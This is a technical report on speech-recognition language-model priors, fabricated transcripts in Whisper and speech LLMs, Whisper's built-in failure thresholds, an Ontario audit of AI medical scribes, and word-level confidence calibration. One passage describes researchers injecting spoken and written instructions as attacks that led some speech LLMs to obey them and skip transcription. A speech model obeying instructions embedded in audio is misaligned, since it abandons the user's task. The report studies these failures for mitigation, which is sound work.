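Zeroing is a good approximation if the network's scores for audio and text together are close to the sum of the scores each would produce alone. The two are never exactly equal, because neural networks contain curved functions. Variani and colleagues found some support for the approximation in their own model, where the combined values mostly stayed in the range where the joint network's curve is almost a straight line.

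Meng and colleagues trained a transducer and an encoder–decoder model on 30,000 hours of recordings from Microsoft services. They tested both models on audiobooks, which were missing from the training data, and on dictation and meetings, which resembled the training data. The table gives the WER for each method and the weight b that worked best for ILME.

| Test and recogniser | No added language model | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | ILME | Weight b |
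|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, transducer | 8.97% | 7.53% | 6.74% | 6.36% | 0.14 |
| Audiobooks, encoder–decoder | 8.61% | 5.33% | 5.09% | 4.87% | 0.10 |
| Dictation, transducer | 16.16% | 15.77% | 15.64% | 14.70% | 0.20 |
| Dictation, encoder–decoder | 14.08% | 12.96% | 12.89% | 12.36% | 0.08 |
| Meetings, transducer | 20.64% | 20.47% | 20.60% | 19.97% | 0.03 |
| Meetings, encoder–decoder | 19.46% | 18.87% | 18.85% | 18.25% | 0.08 |

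ILME had the lowest WER in every row and does not need the extra language model trained on the old transcripts. But the best weights removed only 3% to 20% of the estimated prior's log score. In the "fifteen" example, the posterior favours "fifteen" by 1 in natural logarithms and the prior favours it by 2. Subtracting the whole prior leaves −1, which correctly shows that the sound favoured "fifty". Subtracting a tenth of it leaves +0.8, and the recogniser still writes "fifteen". A weight tuned for the lowest WER can therefore hide a conflict between the sound and the prior that a reader would want to know about.

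In *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022) warn that the estimate of the internal language model may not always be accurate. They trained a single language model to supply the difference between the new prior and the internal one, and it did better than ILME in most of their tests.

### Masking the audio of CTC models

CTC models can also learn which words go together, because their encoders combine information from the whole recording, but they have no decoder or prediction network to read this prior from. In *Mask The Bias*, Das, Sunkara and colleagues (2023) show this learning with a recording of "he is a member of the republican main street partnership". When they masked the sound of "the", the model wrote "public and main street". When they masked "street", it wrote "mainstream partnership".

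Das and colleagues divide the recording into five equal parts and run the model with one part at a time set to zero. For each moment, they keep the outputs that this masking changed substantially and combine them into an estimate of the prior. They then subtract a tenth of the estimate's log score, except where the model gives the blank a probability of 0.9 or more. They also tried masking at word boundaries, but equal parts gave the best results.

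On clearly recorded audiobooks, where the starting WER was 4.0%, shallow fusion with a language model trained on text from the same collection lowered the WER by a relative 20.0%. Also subtracting the estimated prior increased this reduction to 27.5%. On speeches from the European Parliament, subtraction brought no further gain.

Das and colleagues also measured how well the recogniser transcribed words that never occurred in its training data. The F1 score they used combines the share of such words the system found with the share of its findings that were right. On the clear audiobooks, F1 rose from 32.5 with shallow fusion to 43.1 with subtraction. On a harder set, shallow fusion lowered F1 from 33.3 to 27.4, and subtraction brought it back to 33.3. Removing some of a strong prior should help with these words, because the prior does the most damage to words to which it assigns low probability.

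All these methods were designed to let a recogniser use a different language model. None of the results above show whether the subtracted score can identify guessed words, because a correct guess lowers the WER as much as a clearly heard word does. If a passing lorry drowns out the number of minutes, the adapted recogniser still writes a number. The new language model supplies that guess, which is more likely to be right, but the transcript doesn't mark it as a guess.

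### Subtraction against fabricated words

More recent methods use a similar comparison to stop a recogniser from writing words that the recording doesn't support. In contrastive decoding, a program scores each possible next token with the real input and again with a degraded version, then favours tokens that the real input made more probable. Whisper-CD (Ahn, Chae, Park and Shim, 2026) applies this to Whisper. It compares scores for the clean recording with scores for noise, silence and a time-shifted version, according to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

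When lorry noise covers the word, the recogniser should give "fifteen" about the same probability with the real recording as with a silent one. Subtraction would then cancel the lead "fifteen" has over "fifty", but it can't recover the missing sound. A decoder that has to write a word will still write one. The near-zero difference would be useful to a reader, but it is lost unless the program saves it.

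Kuang and colleagues use only the original recording. They work with speech LLMs, whose language models sometimes override the task of transcription. Such a system may translate the English part of a sentence that mixes Mandarin and English. It may also carry out a spoken "please translate" instead of writing it down, repeat a phrase over and over, or leave out most of the speech. Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking (LCAR) intervenes at each token:

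1. Find the most probable next token, and keep every other token with at least 54.9% of its probability. This corresponds to a margin of 0.60 in natural logarithms.
2. Read the attention weights, which determine how much each audio position contributes at this step. Average them over the last four layers of the language model.
3. Use those weights to average the audio vectors, and pass the result through the language model's own output layer. This gives every token an acoustic compatibility score.
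4. Write whichever of the remaining tokens has the highest compatibility score. If the most probable choice is to end the transcript, leave it unchanged.

With "fifteen" at 0.73 and "fifty" at 0.27, LCAR would not consider "fifty", because 0.27 is only 37% of 0.73. In a choice between two words, the less probable one needs a posterior of at least 0.35. LCAR can therefore change near ties but not confident guesses. This can still prevent a long fabrication, because a different token early on can change everything that follows.

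Kuang and colleagues built two sets of 500 mixed-language utterances, one synthetic and one from real recordings, and added spoken and written instructions as attacks. They collected 8,800 failures across four speech LLMs. Another language model detected these failures by comparing the transcripts with the reference texts. A human annotator checked 400 of its detections and agreed with 373.

LCAR removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of the detected failures, depending on the system. On ordinary English audiobooks, it changed the WER by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But a transcript that no longer triggered the detector was often still wrong. Kuang and colleagues compared 3,997 such transcripts with the references. Only 28.8% were faithful (an error rate of 10% or less), and 52.0% contained ordinary recognition errors. The other 19% still had the original kind of failure or had developed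 a new one. Faithful transcripts therefore made up about 13% of the original 8,800 cases.

The probability limit in the first step was essential. When Kuang and colleagues removed it and used the compatibility score to choose from the whole vocabulary, the WER on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points. The score can help to choose between two plausible tokens, but it is far from a stand-alone measure of what the speaker said. Kuang and colleagues say that it is not a calibrated probability.

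*AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces fabrication by learning small adjustments to the parts of Whisper's decoder that read the encoded audio, while leaving Whisper's weights unchanged. The adjustments vary with the attention pattern, for example whether attention is spread over many moments or jumps abruptly. Training on about 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts reduced the share of city-noise clips for which the system wrote text from 89.18% to 1.94%. The right output for those clips is always nothing, so the result doesn't show what AURA would do with one covered word in the middle of a sentence.

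### Expectation inside the encoder

ILME treats the encoder as the source of acoustic evidence and the rest of the network as the source of the prior. The masked "street" already casts doubt on this, since Das and colleagues transcribed that recording without a decoder. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Whisper and in Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM that uses Whisper's encoder.

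The experimenters made 700 synthetic recordings in which the speaker says an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. They then ran each model on white noise, saved its internal values, and mixed them into one component at a time while the model transcribed the sentence again. If the spoken word now appeared, that component had helped produce the error.

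| Model | Errors | Corrected through the encoder | Corrected through the decoder | Corrected through either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 153 | 130 | 126 | 136 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 251 | 171 | 147 | 176 |

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents expectations about meaning as well as sound, and that these expectations can override the acoustic evidence. If the encoder represented only sound, disturbing it with noise should make recognition worse. In a separate test, a simple classifier could tell from the last encoder layer which of two groups, such as fruit or clothing, a spoken word belonged to, with an average accuracy of 85.6%.

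The corrections are weaker evidence about where the prior is located. By subtraction, 120 of Whisper's 153 errors could be corrected from either side, so those errors can't be assigned to one part of the network. All the cases were errors to begin with, so a disturbance could only correct them or leave them wrong. Some may have been close calls that almost any disturbance would have corrected. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the same disturbances spoil a correct transcript.

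Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, skipped one encoder layer at a time in a CTC model and a transducer. Skipping a middle layer made little difference. Skipping the last layer raised the share of transcripts with essentially no four-word sequence in common with the reference by 94 to 99 percentage points in the CTC model and by 42 to 88 in the transducer. The link between sound and text therefore depends heavily on the end of the encoder.

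After losing that link, however, the CTC model mostly wrote garbled fragments and the transducer repeated itself. A language model that judged 354 outputs from these and related experiments found no fluent fabrications. Sayed and colleagues therefore regard the loss as a precondition for fabrication but do not settle where fluent fabrications start.

Sayed and colleagues also tested the transducer's prediction network, the part that ILME treats as a language model. When they replaced its output with zeros, the WER rose to about 3,000%, because the transducer no longer had a record of what it had already written and so kept writing. The prediction network therefore does more than predict likely words. They say the result is not evidence for or against methods such as ILME.

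If the encoder contributes expectations of its own, ILME will leave them in the score as if they were acoustic evidence. Suppose a speaker says "lice", but the recogniser favours "rice" 9 to 1. The decoder's expectations favour "rice" 3 to 1, the encoder's favour it 6 to 1, and the sound favours "lice" 2 to 1, which gives 3 × 6 × ½ = 9. ILME removes only the decoder's factor of 3, and the remaining 3 to 1 looks like acoustic evidence for "rice". A mark based on this ratio would present "rice" as heard, even though the sound favoured "lice".

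### Silent and zeroed input

Lebryk and colleagues measure audio lift by replacing the whole recording with silence, which also removes the encoder's expectations. Those expectations come from the neighbouring speech, so the measure leaves them out of the "before" probability and counts them as part of what the audio added.

Silence is also a problem because the prior averages over all the recordings that could go with the earlier words, while a silent recording is only one of them and has its own typical transcripts. Glazer and colleagues found that a simple classifier could perfectly separate speech from non-speech using the values in most of Whisper's decoder layers, even though they had focused on non-speech clips that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. The decoder's state is therefore likely to differ between silence and speech, and the word probabilities may differ too.

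A vector of zeros inside the network is an even more unusual input, since it corresponds to no recording and the decoder always received a summary of real audio in training. Meng and colleagues replaced that summary with zeros and measured perplexity. On text like the training transcripts, it was 796.7 for the encoder–decoder model and 99.4 for the transducer, compared with 30.1 for a separate language model trained on the same transcripts and about 4,000 for random guessing among all the tokens. They conclude that the decoder needs the encoder's input to work properly as a language model.

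If the estimated prior is too close to uniform, the method fails on guessed words, the ones that need a mark. In the lorry example, "fifteen" had a prior of 0.9 and a posterior of 0.9, so the audio contributed nothing. If zeroing flattens the estimated prior to 0.5, subtraction makes the audio appear to support "fifteen" by 9 to 1, and the guess looks like a clearly heard word.

Unfamiliar input can also make a model produce memorised text. When Glazer and colleagues passed unfinished encoder output to Qwen2-Audio's language model, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared for 390 of 400 recordings, in three languages. They suspect the phrase comes from a collection of emotional speech in the training data. A prior estimated in this way would give far too much probability to a few stock phrases.

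Masking only part of a recording, as Das and colleagues do, avoids some of these problems. The neighbouring speech stays in place, so the "before" probability still reflects what the encoder predicts from it. But few training recordings contain a stretch of zeros mid-sentence, and the length of a mask that covers exactly one word still shows roughly how long that word was.

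## Whisper's fabricated sentences and its built-in warning signs

Whisper sometimes writes whole sentences for silent stretches of ordinary recordings, and some of the methods above feed a recogniser silence on purpose to estimate what it predicts without speech. Most research on fabrication in speech recognition has focused on Whisper, which is very widely used. Whisper's output includes three numbers that can indicate a bad transcript.

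### How Whisper learned to write

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. The supervision is "weak" because nobody checked each transcript against its recording. The developers wrote filters, for example to remove transcripts that another recogniser had probably produced. When they inspected the worst sources by hand, they still found many transcripts that were incomplete or poorly aligned with the audio.

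The developers cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each one with the part of the transcript that fell within it. If a video ends in silence under the caption "Thanks for watching", the silence is paired with those words. They trained the network to output a special no-speech token for segments without speech, but included only a fraction of these segments.

In training, Radford and colleagues sometimes also gave the decoder the text of the preceding segment, hoping it would learn to use this context where the audio was ambiguous. They reported "complete hallucination", in which the transcript is unrelated to the audio. Larger versions of Whisper confused similar-sounding words less often, but fabrications and endless repetitions were more persistent.

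### The *Careless Whisper* study

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues documented how harmful these fabrications can be. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The 437 speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of this speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

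They looked for segments where the two runs differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, then checked these by hand. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second added an instruction to dip sticks in egg wash. Both additions are plausible continuations of a recipe.

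Whisper fabricated text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Over the two runs, these segments produced 312 transcripts with fabricated text, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of those harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained text such as web links or thanks to viewers, which gave the speaker false authority.

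The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Among speakers matched for age, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses cause the difference, because on average 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the other group.

Their regression supports this only in part. Its coefficients imply that an increase in time without voice from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of a fabrication by about 1.28. Longer utterances also raise the odds, but speakers with aphasia averaged 12 words per segment, compared with 16 for the other speakers, which multiplies the odds by about 0.80. These two effects nearly cancel, so most of the gap is still associated with aphasia itself or with something about the recordings that the regression left out.

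Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable fabrications. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favours the other companies, though, because it used only segments on which Whisper had already failed, and another recogniser could have failed on different ones.

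By December 2023, Whisper fabricated text on only 12 of the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the drop to an update the month before. In a fresh sample of 250 segments, they found one new fabrication.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how easily a reader could spot such text. *Calm-Whisper*, a 2025 paper on fabrication in recordings without speech, says reviewers can recognise and remove most fabrications in speech. Koenecke and colleagues argue that readers can recognise a mishearing such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but that an invented quotation can permanently change their impression of a speaker. One of their examples supports them. Whisper added "That's my daughter" after a sentence about a father rescuing a cat from a tree, and nothing in the added words would make a reader suspicious.

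### Text from recordings without speech

When a recording contains no speech, any transcribed word is fabricated, so researchers can count fabrications without a human transcript. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues (2025) ran recordings without speech through Whisper large-v3, which produced text for 40.3% of them. The rate varied with clip length. They also mixed the non-speech sounds into recordings of speech to see how this affected fabrication.

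*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) lists repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases, fillers, applause markers and animal noises among Whisper's common outputs. Some of these correctly describe the sound, such as an animal noise transcribed from a recording of an animal, so the 40.3% figure somewhat overstates how often Whisper invented speech.

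"Thank you" and "thanks for watching" are more revealing, because they point to the captions of online videos. Phrases in other languages are even easier to trace. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects reports from Whisper's users that complete silence produces "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" in Arabic and a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF in German. A subtitler would add such credits where nobody is speaking. In this report's terms, Whisper has a strong prior for a few phrases given silence.

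Barański and colleagues collected the most common fabricated phrases in a "bag of hallucinations", a list used to find and delete them. The list is easy to apply, but a program that matches only the words cannot distinguish a spoken "thank you" from a fabricated one. The list also misses any fabrication that fits its recording, such as the mixing bowl.

Later tests produced very different rates:

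| Test | Recogniser | Share of non-speech clips with text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 86.88% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper small | 72.63% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 35.5% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | FunASR | 29.3% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Seed-ASR | 25.2% |

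The tests used different clips, so the rates are only comparable within each test, but fabrication is clearly no longer limited to OpenAI's models. The last four rows come from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech. Its own system wrote text for 4.5% of the same noise files. Models trained on Whisper's transcripts can also inherit its faults. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper this way. The effect isn't automatic, since *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that Distil-Whisper fabricates less than the original on long recordings.

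The internal values of Whisper's encoder differ between clips that lead to fabrication and clips that don't. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could separate the two using these values, more clearly in deeper layers. Shifting the values during transcription cut large-v3's fabrication rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, but slightly increased errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of over 80% without loss of accuracy. Both methods were designed for clips that should produce no text.

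### Recordings unlike the training data

In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), Atwany, Waheed and colleagues tested 20 recognisers for fabrication in recordings of real speech. Fourteen were versions of Whisper or Distil-Whisper. The recordings included audiobooks, court hearings, medical consultations and air traffic control, with 1,000 clips from each collection. The researchers introduced the hallucination error rate (HER), which is the share of clips that contain a hallucination error. A recogniser that fabricates text in 30 of 1,000 clips has an HER of 3%, regardless of how many words it invents in each clip.

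Distribution shift is a difference between the recordings a system receives and those it learned from. Atwany and colleagues measured it as the distance between the average internal values a network computes for audiobooks and for another collection. HER rose further above its audiobook level as this distance grew, with a correlation of 0.91. Added noise and changes in pitch or speed also increased HER. WER was an unreliable guide to fabrication, since a recogniser could make many errors but few fabrications, or few errors that still included dangerous fabrications.

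The correlation is based on a small number of collections, and it depends on how well GPT-4o mini, the language model that sorted the errors, could recognise a fabrication. The model compared the output with the reference text and had no access to the audio. Some of its decisions are easy to accept, such as classing Whisper large-v3's "Thank you." for "ripped ocean jumper" as a hallucination. It was less clear when another recogniser wrote "What about Erasmus?" for "probably i i had asthma", which the language model and the human annotators both classed as a hallucination. "Erasmus" sounds rather like "had asthma", so at least part of that output is a mishearing under the definition used here, which requires that hallucinated words have no phonetic counterpart in the recording.

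### The three warning signs

Whisper's developers knew that it sometimes fails, and their code checks every 30-second window with three numbers.

The average log probability is the mean log probability of the tokens in Whisper's output. The code treats a transcript as failed if this average is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. OpenAI gives users of its paid service the same limit.

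The compression ratio detects repetition. According to Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition*, it is the length of the text divided by its length after compression with zlib, a standard program that shortens repeated sequences. A ratio above 2.4 counts as a failure. "Thank you." has a ratio of 0.56, because compressing such a short text makes it longer. Written four times in a row, it has a ratio of 2.05 and still passes, but a fifth copy raises the ratio to 2.57, which fails.

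The no-speech probability is the probability that Whisper assigns to the no-speech token before it starts transcribing. Its threshold is 0.6. Radford and colleagues found that this probability alone was not enough to recognise silence, so they combined it with the average log probability.

OpenAI's *Create transcription* includes sample output for an ordinary sentence about a beach on a summer day. The output has an average log probability of −0.29, a compression ratio of 1.24 and a no-speech probability of 0.01, all well within the limits.

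The defaults that Mintlify lists for OpenAI's published code lead to this procedure:

1. Transcribe the window at temperature 0, which means choosing the most probable text.
2. If the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1, treat the window as silent and write nothing.
3. Otherwise, if the average log probability is below −1 or the compression ratio is above 2.4, transcribe the window again at a temperature of 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0.
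4. Keep the first transcript that passes. If none does, keep the last one anyway.

Above temperature 0, Whisper picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities after raising each one to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. If "fifteen" has a probability of 0.9 and "fifty" has 0.1, the odds in favor of "fifteen" are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1.0 but 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, at 0.2. At low temperatures, Whisper therefore usually makes the same choice as at temperature 0, and it picks unlikely words more often as the temperature rises.

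Sampling can break a loop, since a single different token may lead the decoder to produce different text. When the GDELT Project, which analyses news broadcasts, switched sampling off, Whisper gave the same transcript each time, but repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast. GDELT's post about this also quotes Whisper's makers as saying that text from higher temperatures is less likely to be correct.

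Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on seven collections of long recordings. Adding the retries to a search that already compared several candidate transcripts did not change the word error rate (WER) on any of them. Adding the check for silence lowered the average WER from 10.6% to 10.2%.

The retries may also help to explain why the fabrications in *Careless Whisper* changed from run to run, which surprised Koenecke and colleagues because they had left the temperature at 0. According to OpenAI's documentation, a setting of 0 lets the service raise the temperature automatically when a transcript misses the thresholds. If that caused the differences, many of the 187 segments had already failed Whisper's checks, and Whisper still delivered a transcript. A fabrication that passed the checks at temperature 0 would usually have come out the same in both runs. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge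 that their method missed any fabrication that was the same in both runs, so their 1.4% is probably an undercount.

### Why a short, fluent guess passes

The examples below show what the checks catch. The compression ratios of the quoted outputs are calculated with the formula, and the other numbers are invented.

| Recording and output | Average log probability | Compression ratio | No-speech probability | What Whisper does |
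|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear speech, improbable words | −1.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | Tries again |
| Music, "Thank you." five times | −0.2 | 2.57 | 0.40 | Tries again |
| Silence, improbable words | −1.4 | 0.9 | 0.90 | Writes nothing |
| Silence, "Thank you." once | −0.3 | 0.56 | 0.90 | Keeps the text |
| Lorry noise over the number, "The journey takes fifteen minutes." | −0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | Keeps the text |

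In the fourth row, Whisper assigns a 90% probability to there being no speech but keeps the words, because the rule lets a high word probability override the evidence of silence. A phrase that Whisper learned from thousands of silent video endings is the kind of text that will have a high probability.

An earlier version of the code had a related fault, which was fixed in a correction shown on the code-comparison site SemanticDiff. A high no-speech probability alone stopped the retries. If Whisper produced confident, repetitive text over silence, it did not retry, and the later check did not treat the window as silent either, so the repetitions stayed in the transcript.

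The sentence about the bus journey passes because none of the three numbers measures acoustic evidence for a particular word. The average log probability is a posterior, so it is high whether "fifteen" came from the sound or from the prior. The compression ratio depends only on the text. The no-speech probability applies to the whole window, which is full of speech except where the lorry passes.

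Averaging can also hide weak words. Suppose the sentence about the cat takes 24 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, and "That's my daughter." adds five tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The average log-probability over all 29 tokens is −0.25, far above the limit of −1. The code also gives every line of text in a 30-second window the same three numbers, so a reader who saw a warning would not know which part of the window to doubt. In the HALAS tests on real recordings, all three numbers were poor detectors of fabricated words.

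Some of OpenAI's newer models can return a log probability for every token. In OpenAI's sample sentence about a patient with a sore knee, "Hey" has a probability of 0.35, "ideally" has 0.56, and every other token is above 0.95. Having a value for each token solves the averaging problem and would let a program mark single words. But each value is still a posterior, so the "fifteen" obscured by the lorry's noise would still get 0.9.

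Whisper's code has one optional check that uses timing as well. It estimates when each word starts and ends, then looks for words with a probability below 0.15, words shorter than about 0.13 seconds and words longer than 2 seconds. If enough of these occur together with silence around them, the code skips that stretch. Duration is useful because it doesn't depend on how well a phrase fits its context. For example, a "you" that lasts five seconds is suspect even if the word makes sense there. The option is off by default, and it cannot find a guessed word in the middle of continuous speech.

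By default, Whisper also uses the text of the previous window as context for the next one, so a fabricated sentence can affect the text that follows. Turning this off makes repetition less likely but can make names and style less consistent between windows. Even when a passage fails the checks at every temperature, it appears in the transcript as ordinary text. The default settings also stop Whisper from writing most special symbols, including the square brackets that human transcribers put around doubtful words.

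### Removing silence before transcription

A common precaution is voice activity detection (VAD), in which a separate program finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and passes only those to the recogniser. Praat's *speech activity detection with Silero VAD* describes how Praat, a phonetic analysis program, uses one widely used detector. The detector gives each short frame a probability of containing speech, and frames at or above a threshold, normally 0.5, can start a speech segment. Praat drops very short segments, joins segments less than 0.2 seconds apart, and extends each one a little at both ends to avoid cutting off words.

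If the detector removes a silent ending, Whisper can't write "Thanks for watching" over it. VAD is more direct than the no-speech check, which the decoder's confidence can override. But the detector must separate quiet speech from noise. Suppose a patient murmurs "no" and the detector gives those frames a speech probability of 0.4. At the standard threshold, it removes the answer before the audio reaches the recogniser. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep the answer but also let through more coughs, music and traffic.

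A lost word can be worse for a reader than a doubtful one, because the transcript doesn't show that anything is missing. The speakers who most need protection from fabrications may also be the ones who lose words. Koenecke and colleagues counted very weakly detected speech as silence when they measured the share of each segment without voice. Some of the 41% they found for speakers with aphasia may therefore be faint speech that a strict detector would remove.

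VAD also leaves fabrications in segments that are mostly speech. In the control group of *Careless Whisper*, segments with a fabrication had no detectable voice for an average of 16.2% of their length, barely more than the 15.4% in segments without one. Even a perfect detector will keep the word the lorry covers, because somebody is speaking, and Whisper will guess it.

### AI scribes in Ontario

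Doctors now use speech recognition in AI scribes, products that record a consultation, transcribe it and write a structured clinical note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose 20 approved vendors. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the notes with what was said.

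All 20 products made at least one kind of error. Nine added information that was not in the recordings, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

These errors had little influence on the selection. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of 530 points, less than 4%, and a vendor could have scored zero for it and still won approval. Doctors received guidelines on reviewing the notes by hand, but the products did not have to make them confirm they had done so.

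Stephen Crawford, the provincial minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in appointments with patients (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is true of the errors in the audit, but the vendors whose systems made them still won approval. Will Falk, a health care consultant, objected that the evaluation was several years old and that better systems had since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Newer products may well do better, although according to the audit, the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025.

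The evaluators judged finished notes, so the results aren't speech recognition error rates. A wrong drug name could be a mishearing, a guess by the recogniser or a mistake by the language model that wrote the note. "No masses found" looks more like a phrase the language model added because clinical notes often contain it. To identify the source of an error, an evaluator would need the intermediate transcript as well as the recording.

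## Training a model to give each word a confidence score

A recogniser's token probabilities are often a misleading guide to whether a word is correct, so researchers have trained separate networks, and retrained Whisper itself, to give each word a more reliable confidence score.

### From tokens to words

A developer who wants one score per word has to combine the probabilities of each word's tokens. The product, the minimum and the mean can give very different results, as these invented probabilities show.

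| Word | Token probabilities | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fifteen" | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "echocardiogram", one weak token | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| "echocardiogram", no weak token | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If a program marks every word that scores below 0.6, it marks "echocardiogram" in both rows when it uses the product, only in the row with the weak token when it uses the minimum, and in neither row when it uses the mean.

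The product is the probability of one token sequence, and the word itself may be more probable. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pisets* that Whisper can write "cat" as a single token or as "C" and "at", which splits the word's probability between the two sequences. The product also falls as the number of tokens in a word increases. This can be an advantage, because words with more tokens are wrong more often, as Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021) found in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*. On four collections of recordings, the product and the minimum separated correct from wrong words significantly better than an average of the log probabilities did, but did not differ significantly from each other.

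Bondarenko and colleagues got the same ranking with Whisper large-v3 on seven Russian lectures. Marking about 5% of the words could catch 35% of the wrong ones. They also tried marking words that a second recogniser transcribed differently, or that changed when they slowed the recording down. Neither method reliably did better.

### Probabilities that are too high or too low

Raising the probability of the correct token lowers a network's penalty during training, even when that token already ranks first. Training can therefore keep pushing probabilities closer to 1, as Wang, Soltau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers*. On new recordings, some wrong tokens then get extreme probabilities too.

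*Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) compared an encoder–decoder model with an older HMM recogniser of about the same accuracy. The researchers kept only the utterances above a confidence threshold, then raised the threshold. The word error rate of the remaining utterances fell steadily with the HMM recogniser, but with the encoder–decoder model it rose sharply near the top of the scale because some of the most confident transcripts were badly wrong.

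Each token's probability also depends on the earlier tokens, which may themselves be wrong. *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (Meripo and Konam, 2022) gives an example from a medical conversation, where the recogniser transcribed the drug name in "Keep her on the Symbicort for a while" as "civil court". Once "civil" is in the transcript, "court" can get a high probability even though the speaker didn't say it. In training, the decoder always received the correct earlier words (teacher forcing), so Li and colleagues are uncertain how well calibrated it is after an error.

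Some probabilities are too low instead. Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and picks the one with the best total score. The winning transcript may contain a token that ranked second or third at its own step. Even if the word is right, its token's probability cannot exceed 0.5 if it ranked second, or one third if it ranked third. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, identify this as a systematic cause of scores that are too low.

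### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose a recogniser writes 100 words, of which 80 are correct, and a scorer gives each word one of three confidence values.

| Confidence | Words | Correct words | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of words: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.075. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap, 0.20. Real scores take many values, so evaluators first sort them into ranges.

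A scorer that gave all 100 words a confidence of 0.80 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help anyone find the 20 wrong words. Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) measures how much a scorer improves on that constant score. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the actual outcome. For a word with confidence c, that probability is c if the word is correct and 1 − c if it is wrong.

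NCE = (penalty of the constant − penalty of the scorer) / penalty of the constant

In the example, the constant has a total penalty of 50.0 and the scorer has 46.7, so the NCE is 0.07. A perfect scorer gets 1, the constant gets 0, and anything worse than the constant gets a negative score. The seven wrong words with a confidence of 0.95 account for 21.0 of the 46.7, so a few confident errors can lower the NCE substantially. Changing 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.60 would close all the gaps between confidence and accuracy and raise the NCE to 0.14.

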